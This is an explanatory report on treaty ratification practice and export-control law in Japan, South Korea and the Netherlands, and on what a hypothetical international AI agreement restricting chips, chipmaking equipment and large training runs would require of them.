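# Changing export-control law before ratifying an AI treaty: Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands

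## From signature to ratification, and what export-control law does

Ratification is the formal act by which a state agrees to be bound by a treaty. It sometimes comes years after signature, and domestic law is a common reason for the delay. A treaty that restricts trade in a product obliges governments to control private companies, which they can do only with powers granted by their own law. Some governments, including Japan's, follow law-first practice, meaning they will not ratify until parliament has passed every law needed to carry out the treaty. Others ratify first and pass any missing laws afterwards.

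The practice matters for AI because states may one day agree to restrict advanced chips, the equipment that makes them, and very large computing runs. No such agreement exists as of December 2026, so any account of how a country would carry one out has to assume its terms.

It would be hard to leave Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands out of an AI treaty. Japanese firms supply much of the world's chipmaking equipment and many of the specialised materials, such as the light-sensitive coatings called photoresists. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns.

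### The life of a treaty

States begin by negotiating a text. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the United Nations treaty on how states make and keep treaties, two-thirds of the states present and voting at an international conference can adopt the text, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state to it.

States then sign the treaty, usually by simple signature, which is subject to later ratification. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, a guide for officials who handle treaties, a state that signs this way takes on no positive duties under the treaty. It must only refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. For example, if a government signed a ban on exporting a machine and then helped manufacturers rush a year's stock out of the country, other signatories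 could accuse it of breaking this rule.

Government lawyers do much of the domestic work before anyone signs. In Japan, the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the cabinet's legal office, checks the text for consistency with national legislation before the cabinet decides on signature, according to the Government of Japan's *Treaties not requiring parliamentary approval* (2026), an official reply to a questionnaire. *Domestic Procedure for Treaty Making*, from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a similar process. The Ministry of Government Legislation reviews the text and decides whether the National Assembly must consent, the State Council (the cabinet) deliberates, and the president approves.

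Parliamentary approval is a parliament's consent to the government's joining a treaty. The Dutch rule is the broadest of the three. Under the 2008 text of the constitution, reproduced in the Constitute Project's *Netherlands 1814 (rev. 2008)* (2008), a treaty binds the Kingdom only if the States General, the two-chamber parliament, has approved it beforehand, except in cases that an act specifies. An act may also allow parliament to approve a treaty tacitly, by not objecting.

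The Diet, Japan's parliament, must approve any treaty that requires Japan to pass a new act, change an existing one, or merely keep an existing one in force. The government therefore cannot bypass the Diet by arguing that current law already covers everything in the treaty. The Diet must also approve treaties that require spending beyond the approved budget or that are sufficiently important politically. South Korea's constitution instead lists the subjects on which treaties need parliamentary approval, including trade, restrictions on sovereignty and "legislative matters". An agreement on chips and computing would very probably need a parliamentary vote in all three countries, even if it required little or no new law.

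Implementing legislation is separate from ratification and creates the powers, prohibitions and penalties a government needs to meet its treaty duties. International law does not fix when a parliament must pass it. The *Signature and Ratification Guide* from the CTBTO, the organisation that prepares for the nuclear test-ban treaty, allows for legislation before, alongside or immediately after ratification. According to the United Nations handbook, the interval between signature and ratification is meant to give states time to win domestic approval and enact any laws they need. In general there is no deadline for ratification, so a signatory can take ten years.

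A state ratifies a treaty by depositing an instrument of ratification, signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister, with the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. Only this deposit ratifies the treaty internationally, though newspapers often say a parliament has "ratified" a treaty when it votes to approve it.

Even after a state ratifies, the treaty may not yet bind anyone. The treaty's own terms determine when it enters into force, commonly by setting a minimum number of ratifications and sometimes by naming particular states that must be among them. If the text is silent, the Vienna Convention brings the treaty into force only once every negotiating state has consented to be bound, so one country's slow legislature can delay it for all the others. For a state that ratifies after the treaty is in force, the duties normally begin at once.

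### Acts of parliament and government orders

How long a country needs before it can ratify depends largely on whether each treaty duty requires an act of parliament or a government order. An act of parliament is a law that the legislature passes. In the Netherlands, a government bill normally goes to the Council of State for advice, then to the Lower House, which can amend it, then to the Upper House, which cannot, and finally to the King for signature. A government order is a binding rule that a cabinet or minister makes under powers granted by an existing act, without a new vote in parliament.

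Japan's export controls have three layers, according to *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) by the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which runs the system. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 (FEFA) provides the framework, two cabinet orders list the controlled goods and technologies, and ministerial orders add technical specifications. Parliament passed the act, but the government can change the orders by itself.

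Japan's cabinet routinely amends the list of controlled exports by order. On 11 November 2025 it approved an order adding peptide synthesisers, certain alloy powders and modules containing field-programmable logic devices (chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture). The government published the order three days later and set the new entries to take effect on 14 February 2026, according to METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Export Trade* (2025). No bill went to the Diet, and the change took just over three months from decision to legal force, most of it notice to exporters.

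An order can only use powers granted by the act it is issued under. Article 75 of South Korea's constitution (Korea Law Research Institute, *Constitution of the Republic of Korea*, 1987) allows the president to issue decrees on matters that an act delegates "with the scope specifically defined", and on matters necessary to enforce acts. A minister whose act concerns exports can add a machine to the export list, but probably cannot order a data centre in Seoul to report how many chips it owns, because nothing leaves the country.

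The other limit concerns punishment, and all three constitutions contain a version of it. A Japanese cabinet order may carry penalties only where an act authorises them. The same rule applies to Dutch orders and other general regulations, and an act must also determine the penalties. In South Korea nobody may be punished except as an act provides. If an act makes it an offence to export anything on the control list without a licence, the government can therefore extend that offence to a new product by order, but it cannot create a new offence that way.

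### Why a gap in domestic law is no excuse

If a government ratifies a treaty and parliament then rejects the implementing bill, the state is still bound once the treaty is in force and must perform it in good faith under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention. Under Article 27, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform a treaty. Without this rule, a state could escape any treaty by changing its own statutes or leaving them unchanged. Article 46 makes one narrow exception, for a state whose consent to the treaty manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties, but this clearly does not cover a missing licensing power or penalty.

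The state in this example is in breach from the day its duties begin, whatever its ministers intended. A government that wants to avoid this has a reason to pass the laws first.

Some constitutions seem to offer a way round the problem because they are monist, meaning that treaties become part of domestic law without a separate statute. Under Article 6 of the South Korean constitution, a duly concluded and promulgated treaty has the same effect as domestic law. The Netherlands goes further, because treaty provisions that are capable of binding everyone do so directly once published, and courts must set aside conflicting statutes. In dualist countries such as Australia, a treaty does not change domestic law until parliament acts. The Rule of Law Education Centre, an Australian educational body, gives the example of the Racial Discrimination Act 1975, which carries a United Nations convention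 into Australian law.

Monism is of limited help when a treaty regulates companies. A clause such as "each party shall license exports of advanced chips" is addressed to states. It does not name the licensing office, the application form or the penalty for a violation, so a prosecutor in The Hague or Seoul could not charge anyone under it. Heikal (2025), in *International Treaty Enforcement Between Constitutional Text and Institutional Practice*, finds that despite the plain wording of Article 6, South Korean courts apply treaties more or less directly depending on the subject, the clarity of the rule and how much legislation supports it. Even a monist country therefore needs domestic rules for export restrictions, and the question is again whether an order is enough or parliament has to act.

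### One machine leaves Japan

Export control is a licensing system. Companies can generally sell abroad, but they need the state's permission for certain goods, buyers and uses. For example, a Japanese company that has sold an etching machine, which cuts circuit patterns into silicon wafers, to a chip factory in Malaysia may need a licence to export it.

The company first has to check whether the machine is on the control list, which sets out the goods and technologies that need an export licence. Japan's list follows what governments agree in four international groups, known as export control regimes, each covering a class of weapons or sensitive goods. The one most relevant to chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 42 members at the end of 2024 according to METI's *Security Export Control Guidance [Introduction]* (2025). The list defines goods by their technical specifications, so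 one model of etching machine may need a licence while a simpler model from the same factory does not. Listed goods need a licence whatever their destination, though the procedure may be lighter for shipments to an ally.

The exporter is responsible for checking the machine against the list. A trading company that did not build the machine will usually ask the manufacturer for a classification certificate, according to CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export control. The exporter remains responsible even with a certificate. In one violation that METI describes to exporters, a company relied on a manufacturer's certificate that turned out to be wrong, and so shipped controlled goods without a licence.

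If the machine is on the list, the company applies to the Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry. Officials want to know who will receive the machine, what the factory makes and whether the machine might be passed on to someone else. The legal destination is normally the country where the cargo finally lands, but if it is clear that the buyer will use the goods in another country, that country counts instead. A machine that stops in Malaysia on its way to a factory in another country is legally an export to the country where the factory is.

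If the machine is not on the list, the company must still check whether catch-all controls apply. These require a licence for unlisted items depending on who will use them and for what. Japan has long applied them where goods might help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and they can cover almost any product, with food and timber among the few exceptions. An exporter must apply for a licence if it learns of such a use, if the buyer's record gives cause for concern, or if the minister sends it a notice.

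The cabinet extended the check in 2025, again by order. For conventional weapons, the check now requires exporters of certain goods, including machine tools, integrated circuits and inspection equipment, to consider both the use and the buyer. To help them, METI (2025) publishes a list of foreign organisations that call for care, and it added names to the list for the new rules, scheduled for 9 October 2025. The revision also extends the catch-all system to 27 trusted countries, including South Korea and the Netherlands. METI can now require a licence for an unlisted item going to one of these countries by notifying the exporter.

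The company then needs an export permission under the Customs Act, which is legally distinct from the minister's licence and serves a different purpose. The export usually takes place when the crew loads the machine onto a ship or aircraft bound abroad. CISTEC notes that a delivery to a foreign embassy in Tokyo or an American base in Japan is therefore not an export.

A company that exports without a required licence risks prosecution. As of October 2026, the maximum penalties are ten years in prison and, for companies, a fine of ¥1 billion (Hamamoto 2026, *Japan FEFTA Penalties for Export Violations*). The heaviest penalties apply only to the most serious violations.

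### Technology sent by e-mail or taught in person

The etching machine is of limited use without the knowledge to run it. Before the factory in Malaysia can produce chips, the seller's engineers may e-mail process settings, share drawings through an online folder, or spend weeks training the local staff. None of this passes through a port. FEFA covers technology in Article 25, separately from goods in Article 48, and a second cabinet order lists the controlled technologies. If the settings or drawings meet the specifications on that list, the seller needs a licence to share them, just as it does to ship the machine. The same applies to what an engineer explains aloud.

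The rules can also apply when the information never leaves the country. Japan controls "deemed exports", in which someone in Japan passes controlled technology to a person there who has certain foreign ties. METI's clarification of those rules took effect in May 2022. Exporters must also report to METI before transferring a few especially sensitive technologies. According to the compliance blog of the Japanese company TIMEWELL, the ministry expanded that group by notice in August 2026, including technology for gallium nitride substrates, a base material for some advanced chips.

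Export controls are much harder to enforce on technology sent electronically than on machines. A customs officer can open a container and compare it with the paperwork, but nobody inspects a company's outgoing email, so the authorities depend on the exporter to classify its own technology, apply for a licence and keep records. They learn most of what they know about a breach after the file has been sent.

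## Why governments change their laws before ratifying

Passing the necessary laws first is not strictly part of Japan's procedure for ratifying treaties. Seta's *Japan Country Report*, a survey of how Japan carries out treaties on piracy, hostage-taking and similar crimes, includes the step only because Japan follows it "as a custom".

Japan's constitution does not require the government to change its laws before ratifying a treaty. The *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice of Japan*, by the British research institute BIICL and the Singaporean institute CIL, gives the relevant articles in English. Article 73 lets the cabinet conclude treaties but requires the Diet's approval either before or, "depending on circumstances", afterwards. Article 98 requires Japan to faithfully observe the treaties it concludes. Neither article mentions implementing legislation,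 so a cabinet could win approval for a chip treaty, ratify it and send the Diet the necessary bill a year later.

### From negotiation to ratification

Work on domestic law begins while diplomats are still negotiating. Japan's Foreign Ministry is responsible for concluding treaties, but it rarely prepares one alone. According to Seta, transport ministry staff represent Japan at meetings of the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, and officials from the finance, agriculture and economy ministries joined the Foreign Ministry in trade talks with South Korea. The ministries often disagree about what Japan should accept and have to settle on one position.

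Japan's ministries usually agree on how the country would carry out a treaty, including whether it needs a new act or an amendment, before the negotiating states settle the final text. If METI warned the negotiators that FEFA did not let the government make data centres report their chips, they could still ask for a weaker clause or a longer transition. Once the text is final, Japan can pass the law, stay outside the treaty, or enter a reservation (a statement excluding a particular clause) if the treaty allows one.

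Officials then translate the treaty into Japanese, and the ministry responsible for its subject drafts the bill. The same ministry is responsible for submitting the bill to the Diet, according to *日本における国際文書の国内実施* (Fukui [福井], 2024), a review of how Japan carries out non-proliferation agreements. For chip exports, this would be METI. No ministry is as clearly responsible for licensing large training runs, so the ministries would probably first have to decide which of them should draft the rules.

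Japan's Cabinet Legislation Bureau examines the translated treaty and the bill together. It checks whether the bill fits the constitution and existing laws, whether the wording expresses what the drafters intend, whether the articles are in a sensible order, and whether the spelling and vocabulary match earlier statutes. The bureau's staff are seconded from other ministries, and they rewrite drafts with the officials who submitted them.

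In the Diet, the foreign affairs committee of each house considers the treaty, while the bill goes to the committee that covers its subject. An amendment to FEFA would probably go to the economy, trade and industry committee. The committees could in theory reach opposite conclusions, but Seta reports that this causes no problem in practice, because the ministries and the bureau have already reconciled the texts.

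The Diet can amend a bill, but the government and most scholars hold that it can only approve or reject a treaty. The decision of the lower house, the House of Representatives, on a treaty becomes the Diet's if the upper house disagrees and a joint committee finds no compromise, or if the upper house takes no final action within 30 days.

In Japan, an ordinary bill is harder to pass than a treaty. Under Article 59 of the constitution, if the upper house rejects a bill, the lower house can override it only with a two-thirds vote of the members present. A government without an upper-house majority may therefore win approval for a treaty but fail to pass the law that carries it out. Under the practice of changing the law first, it would then hold off ratifying.

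Once the treaty and the new law have both passed, Japan's cabinet concludes the treaty, the Emperor attests the instrument of ratification, and the government publishes the treaty in the official gazette. The new law does not have to take effect immediately. Japan passed its law for the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1997, and that law has still not taken effect because the treaty is not in force.

### The Ohira criteria

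Article 73 refers to "treaties" without distinguishing an arms-control convention from an exchange of notes about a development loan. The accepted test for which agreements need the Diet's approval comes from a statement by Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira on 20 February 1974. According to the record of the House of Representatives Foreign Affairs Committee (外務委員会), members had worried in the previous year's session that the government could change important commitments without consulting them. One case concerned notes that might alter how much enriched uranium the United States supplied to Japan, and another a cocoa agreement that the government had applied provisionally before the Diet approved it. The committee asked the ministry to explain its position.

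In his answer, Ohira set out the three grounds on which treaties still go to the Diet: legislation, spending and political importance. The first includes agreements that only require Japan to keep existing laws in place, and agreements that affect the state's sovereignty as a whole, such as transfers of territory. The third covers agreements that legally define basic relations between Japan and another country, or between states in general, and therefore require ratification to take effect.

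The government may conclude other agreements without Diet approval if it can carry them out within existing law, the current budget and treaties the Diet has already approved. Ohira stressed that an agreement's content decides whether it needs that approval, whatever its title or form, so the government cannot avoid the Diet by calling a treaty an exchange of notes.

The Diet has a say before the government promises other states that Japan will keep existing legislation, because the promise would bind future Diets even though the government can already do what the agreement requires. For example, FEFA already lets METI require licences for exports of listed chips, and a future Diet could repeal that power. If Japan had promised always to require those licences, repeal would put it in breach of the agreement.

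Later adjustments are easier. Suppose the Diet approved an AI agreement and the parties later lowered the performance threshold above which chips need a licence. The government could probably agree to the new threshold without another vote if the treaty provided for such changes and FEFA already covered the additional chips. Ohira promised to give the committee important arrangements of this kind soon after the government concluded them, so that members could follow how it was applying the treaty.

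The criteria come from custom. Ebara (頴原) traces their origins in *日本国憲法の国会承認条約の範囲をめぐる政府見解の源流に関する一考察*, which finds that after the war a Japanese committee on constitutional reform drafted clauses naming the treaties that needed parliamentary approval. The draft constitution that the American occupation authorities handed over omitted the list. The Foreign Ministry wanted to restore it, but in April 1946 it accepted that practice would determine which treaties needed approval.

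Practice took a long time to define the scope of Article 73. In its prepared answers for the 1946 parliamentary debate, the ministry hoped that custom or supplementary legislation would define it. Somebody wrote on a draft of those answers that such legislation would be unconstitutional, because an ordinary law could not narrow a power that the constitution gave the Diet. In 1950 the head of the ministry's Treaties Bureau told a committee that the article covered treaties in a very broad sense, and that approval could come later when circumstances made this unavoidable. A 1952 ministry memorandum still did not list what the article covered.

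Earlier scholars traced Ohira's three categories to ministry papers of 1946, which contain a similar list. Ebara doubts that the link is that direct, since the early lists mostly borrowed examples from foreign constitutions, whereas Ohira derived the first two categories from the Diet's constitutional powers to make law under Article 41 and to authorise spending under Article 85.

### Why the law comes first

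Article 98(2) states in full: "The treaties concluded by Japan and established laws of nations shall be faithfully observed." The government and nearly all scholars read this as giving treaties legal force inside Japan without further procedure. The government and the courts also rank treaties above statutes, according to Seta. Japan might therefore seem to need implementing laws less than other countries do, since a treaty already outranks any conflicting statute.

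Japanese courts do not apply every treaty directly, however. In 1993 the Tokyo High Court considered whether the parties had intended direct application and whether the provision was precise. It required more precision where a rule obliges the state to act, involves public spending, or overlaps with an existing domestic system. The courts have consistently applied the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human rights treaty, directly.

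A clause requiring each party to license chip exports would do badly on this test, because it would oblige the state to act and would overlap with FEFA's procedure, definitions and exemptions. A judge applying the clause to a company would have to guess how it fits with FEFA. Amending FEFA before ratifying removes the problem, because the company then has one set of rules to follow.

Japan has even less room to apply a treaty directly in criminal law. Under Article 31 of the constitution, the state may not take a person's life or liberty, or impose any other criminal penalty, "except according to procedure established by law". Seta reports that Japanese courts have never applied a treaty directly in criminal matters, probably because of this article. If a treaty obliges Japan to punish something that is not yet a crime, the Diet has to make it one.

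Japan, for example, amended its hostage law when it joined the convention against hostage-taking in 1987. The Diet had passed the law after hijackers seized a Japan Airlines flight in 1977. It amended the law because the convention covered taking hostages to compel any third party to act, while the Japanese offence did not adequately cover threats against third parties outside the victim's family.

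It also added Article 4(2) to the Penal Code, which lets Japan prosecute crimes committed abroad whenever a treaty obliges it to. The Diet therefore does not have to pass a separate rule on jurisdiction for each new treaty. The article covers only crimes that the Penal Code already defines, so it would not help with an offence that belongs in FEFA or one that does not exist yet.

The Japanese government prepared two acts for the convention against terrorist financing, which it ratified in June 2002. One made such financing a crime, and the other required banks to check their customers' identities. The second is closer to what an AI agreement might need, because it placed a continuing duty on private companies, most of which would never commit the crime.

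The remaining reason is that, without the necessary statute, Japan would be in breach of international law from the day its treaty obligations began. The government would also be violating Article 98(2) of the constitution, which requires it to observe treaties faithfully. An official who recommended ratifying early would have to defend both breaches, possibly for years, with no control over when the Diet might vote.

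Early preparation also lets lawyers look for conflicts between the treaty and the constitution. Scholars disagree about which ranks higher in Japan, but the government holds that the constitution prevails. A statute cannot cure a constitutional defect, so the Cabinet Legislation Bureau has to find it while the government can still renegotiate or refuse to join. Ebara, in *日本国憲法第九十八条第二項成立過程再考*, describes a standing tension between the duty to perform a treaty and the constitutional conditions for binding citizens. The tension can exist even where no treaty clause openly contradicts the constitution.

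### Ratifying without new law

Under the law-first practice, a government checks its existing law before ratifying a treaty and changes it only where necessary. When Japan ratified the 1988 convention on the safety of maritime navigation in April 1998, the government passed no new law because it judged that ordinary crimes such as homicide, injury, unlawful confinement and damage to property already covered the convention's offences. Article 4(2) of the Penal Code filled the gaps in jurisdiction. Ratification can be quick when the law needs no changes.

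The check focuses on what a treaty requires Japan to do and can leave out what it only permits. In April 2002, two Filipino sailors on the tanker Tajima killed a Japanese crew member on the high seas off Taiwan. The ship had a Japanese operator but flew the flag of Panama. Japan could have claimed jurisdiction under international law because the victim was Japanese, but it had no domestic law for trying the case.

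The ship's crew had to hold the two men for about a month, until Panama asked Japan to arrest them provisionally. Their transfer to Panama took another month, and a Panamanian court acquitted them in 2005. Japan changed its Penal Code in July 2003 so that it could prosecute certain serious crimes against its nationals abroad.

Japan similarly joined the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea in the 1990s but had no specific offence of piracy until 2009, when attacks off Somalia led the Diet to create one. The convention lets any state prosecute pirates it captures on the high seas, but without the offence Japan could not prosecute foreigners whose acts had no connection with the country.

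Japan used the new law within two years. In March 2011 an American warship captured four suspected pirates on a Japanese-owned tanker that flew the flag of the Bahamas. Japan sent coast guard officers to Djibouti to arrest them, and prosecutors in Tokyo charged them under the 2009 act.

These cases support the law-first approach, since in each one Japan could act only after it had a statute. They also suggest that officials may apply the approach too narrowly, by checking only whether Japanese law covers a treaty's obligations. An AI agreement might require each party to prosecute chip smugglers on its own territory but only permit it to prosecute those who operate abroad. Japan could then lack the law it needs to prosecute smugglers who operate abroad, and might discover this only when a case arose.

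### South Korea and the Netherlands

South Korea and the Netherlands can also choose whether to pass implementing legislation before ratifying. Neither constitution requires it, so a government that legislates first does so as a matter of policy.

Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution give some treaty provisions direct effect, which could leave parliament fewer gaps to fill before ratification. If an AI treaty clearly banned exports of a specified machine, the ban might bind ASML without any new Dutch law, though licensing and penalties would still need domestic rules.

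South Korea's constitution does not give treaties the same clear priority over statutes, so an old statute that contradicts the treaty could cause a dispute about which rule applies. This makes it more useful to change the statute before ratifying.

Fukui contrasts Japan's system with that of some other states, where a head of state can give an agreement domestic effect at once by decree, without parliamentary approval. Such a government could carry out a chip treaty sooner than Japan could, but companies and legislators would have less opportunity to find mistakes in the rules, and a successor could presumably withdraw the decree just as quickly. Fukui, a former practitioner in the field, regards Japan's slower system as a good example for other countries.

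### The high-seas agreement

Japan's most recent test of the custom was the agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction (the BBNJ agreement), which protects species in the high seas and the deep seabed. States adopted it in June 2023, the Diet approved it on 23 May 2025, and Japan deposited its instrument of accession on 12 December 2025. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification. The Foreign Ministry stated in its explanatory notes that Japan needed no new legislation.

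The agreement nevertheless imposes detailed duties that reach individuals and companies. A party must ensure that certain planned activities undergo an environmental impact assessment before it authorises them. It must also ensure that an international information system receives notice before anyone under its jurisdiction collects marine genetic resources, which are biological materials that may be useful in research or medicine.

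The notice is due six months before collection, or as early as possible. It must cover the project's purpose, area, equipment, ship and sponsoring institution. Another notice, due within a year of collection, must include the location of the samples and genetic data. The government can supply this information only if researchers provide it.

Japan relied on guidelines for part of the task. On 10 June 2025, the Ministry of the Environment issued non-binding guidance on impact assessments. The treaty allows this because it requires each party to take "the necessary legislative, administrative or policy measures, as appropriate". A government can satisfy this clause without a statute if its other measures work.

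In *Challenges of the BBNJ Agreement*, the international lawyer Kanehara (2026) argues that the government did not properly explain these duties to the people who must follow them. The agreement uses the phrase "jurisdiction or control" to define many of the activities a state must regulate, but in places it refers to jurisdiction alone. Without a clear explanation of "control", a company planning an expensive expedition may not be able to tell which country's rules apply. A chip treaty could raise the same difficulty for a Japanese company that runs a data centre in Malaysia through a local subsidiary.

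The government's answers in the Diet added to the confusion. Under the agreement, a state must carry out a full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an activity may cause "substantial pollution of or significant and harmful changes to the marine environment". This threshold determines who has to pay for an assessment and which projects can go ahead without one. A Foreign Ministry official twice described it without mentioning pollution, although the ministry's written notes included it. Kanehara calls these remarks incomprehensible, given how carefully international lawyers have developed such thresholds since an early twentieth-century dispute over fumes from a Canadian smelter.

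Kanehara also asks whether researchers will need permission in advance, how the authorities will collect the information, and whether the burden will be excessive. An implementing bill would normally have to answer these questions, because the ministry drafting it must specify who reports, which office receives the report and what happens if someone ignores the duty. A committee can then question each choice. The government decided that it needed no law and so lost much of this discussion, though it could have explained the duties just as fully in its notes.

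In defence of the government's approach, the official told the Diet that Japan wanted to join early and help write the rules at the parties' meetings, so that the notification procedure would not burden researchers unduly. He also said that the ministry knew of no Japanese company developing products from these resources, and that researchers at universities and a national research agency had done the collecting so far. The state can probably influence such institutions through funding and administrative guidance. The agreement's compliance committee must also be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so early mistakes are unlikely to lead to sanctions.

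The high-seas agreement is a useful precedent for technical cooperation between governments but a weak one for controls on the advanced chip industry. Commercial companies would have to report or seek licences, their data is valuable to competitors, and some of them would lose sales by complying. If the AI treaty obliged Japan to punish violations, Japan could not meet that obligation through guidance, because of Article 31.

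### Delay and the risk of a veto

Critics of changing the law first object mainly that it makes countries join treaties late. Japan took more than a decade after signing to join conventions on organised crime and cybercrime. States that join earlier can shape the detailed rules in the meantime, an argument Japan's Foreign Ministry made for joining the high-seas agreement promptly. In an AI treaty, the parties might decide in the first year which chips count as advanced, how inspectors handle trade secrets and what a licence application must contain. Those decisions would affect Japanese equipment makers even if Japan had not taken part.

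Defenders of changing the law first can answer that the missing law causes the delay even if ratification comes first. If Japan ratified first, it would still have to draft the bill, check it and win a vote. Until then, it could not prosecute or license anything the old law did not cover, and the other parties would have Japan's promise without the controls that made it valuable.

The answer is convincing for a treaty that depends on one new power, but less so for a treaty with many duties, most of which Japan could already perform. Suppose METI could restrict chip exports by order on the day of ratification, but the Diet still had to create a register of chips held in data centres. Waiting for the register would also delay Japan's legal commitment to the export restrictions, although METI could start them voluntarily.

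Legislation also accounts for only part of the time it takes to join a treaty. Japan needed no new act for the high-seas agreement, but still took two and a half years to accede after the agreement was adopted. Translation, review by the bureau and scheduling in the Diet take time even when the legal check finds no gap.

The second complaint is that the practice gives domestic opponents a veto. An opposition that controls the upper house cannot stop a treaty, since the lower house prevails after 30 days, but it may be able to stop the implementing bill. Companies can also lobby over the details of the bill long after treaty negotiations have ended. If the government refuses to ratify without the law, a defeat on a penalty clause or a reporting requirement can keep the country out of the whole treaty.

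Supporters of changing the law first say it lets the Diet do its job as the state's sole law-making organ under Article 41 of the Constitution. If the government ratified first, members would be under heavy pressure to accept clauses they might otherwise have improved, because rejecting the bill would leave Japan in breach of the treaty. If the law comes first and members weaken the bill so far that it no longer meets the treaty's terms, the cabinet can still decline to ratify without breaking a promise.

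Supporters of early ratification can reply that the Diet already has a free vote when it approves the treaty, and that members who object to the duties should say so then. This is a fair point if the treaty spells out what companies must do. It is weaker if the treaty leaves the penalties, exemptions and reporting rules to each state, as most regulatory treaties do to some extent, because members can hardly judge the effect on Japanese companies until they see the bill.

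*The Current Practice of Making and Applying International Agreements in Japan* (Mori, 2019), by a former head of the Foreign Ministry's Treaties Division, describes a similar conflict over the Ohira criteria. Mori considers the criteria very well crafted but finds that the growing need to manage a wide range of foreign affairs has strained them. Japan has to conclude the agreements it needs in good time while leaving the Diet enough control. An AI treaty would sharpen this conflict because the technology changes quickly and the controls would impose costs on some of Japan's most important exporters.

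The practice may also encourage officials to read treaties narrowly. If finding a gap means drafting a bill, negotiating with other ministries and risking defeat in the upper house, a ministry has a reason to conclude that guidance is enough. With an AI agreement, it might decide that voluntary production reports from chipmakers would satisfy the treaty. The government could then ratify quickly while formally following the custom, but if a company declined to report, the ministry would have no power to compel it.

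## What an AI agreement would require chipmaking states to do

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no requirements for their export-control law.

The United States and China have agreed on much less than a treaty. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue for November, according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Chinese state media reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to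 keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two governments published no agreed text. Neither has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

For now, the only detailed accounts of what a chipmaking state might have to do come from researchers and campaigners.

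### The drafts

The fullest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as one example of such an agreement. The drafters call their numbers guesses and expect that in practice several treaties would be used instead of one.

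The United States and China would hold most of the power. At first, they would be the only members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and oversee a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) that coordinates registers and inspections. The CTB's director could change the limits on training immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting posed a security risk. The Council could also amend the treaty without the other parties' consent.

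This would undermine the practice of changing the law first. Japan could pass every necessary statute and ratify, and the United States and China could then add a duty that Japanese law did not cover, leaving Japan in breach until the Diet acted. A Japanese government would probably have to insist on a right to refuse amendments before it could recommend the treaty to the Diet.

The main proposal of 2026, *AI 2040*, is a scenario rather than a treaty text. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published it in July. Under its recommended course, "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop developing new models while continuing to run existing ones, and most of the world's states join a consortium by 2030, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* lists the instruments this would require,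 including chip tracking, data-centre monitoring, controls on training runs and audit rights. Other states would have about a year to join, whereas Japan has taken more than a decade to join some conventions.

Earlier proposals address some of the same issues. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of the most capable AI models.

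Recent papers on verification focus on engineering and largely leave out the law. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines whether chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls could detect or stop violations but expressly excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals depend on technology that does not yet exist in a form governments could rely on, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model. Until it does, a treaty would have to rely on paperwork and on-site inspectors, and governments would need legal powers to demand the paperwork and admit the inspectors.

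Taken together, these texts and existing American rules suggest eight duties for a chipmaking state.

### Chips, machines and know-how sent abroad

Duty 1 is to license chip exports. Article VI of the MIRI draft provides that "No Party sells or transfers AI chips or AI chip manufacturing equipment" unless the CTB authorises and tracks the transaction. Sales of AI chips between parties have "a presumption of approval", and sales to other states "a presumption of denial". The company would apply to its own government for a licence, and the government would give the CTB at least 14 days' notice and wait for its approval. As in ordinary export control, the regulated act is a shipment across a border, but the national licensing office would have to refuse any sale that an international body had not approved.

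The draft also covers chips that have little to do with AI. Any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including the processors in modern phones, would need authorisation before it went to a state outside the treaty. The draft's treatment of high-bandwidth memory, South Korea's main contribution to AI hardware, is less clear. It defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", which may not cover memory sold on its own, but it lists memory among the products whose manufacture the CTB would monitor. The precise definitions are left to an annex.

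Duty 2 is to license exports and servicing of chipmaking equipment. The MIRI draft is stricter about this equipment than about chips, because a factory can produce chips for many years, while each chip is useful for only a few. Even a sale between two parties to the treaty would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which would weigh the risk of the buyer's country diverting the machine or leaving the treaty. If ASML wanted to sell a lithography machine to Samsung, the Dutch government could license the sale only if both the United States and China agreed.

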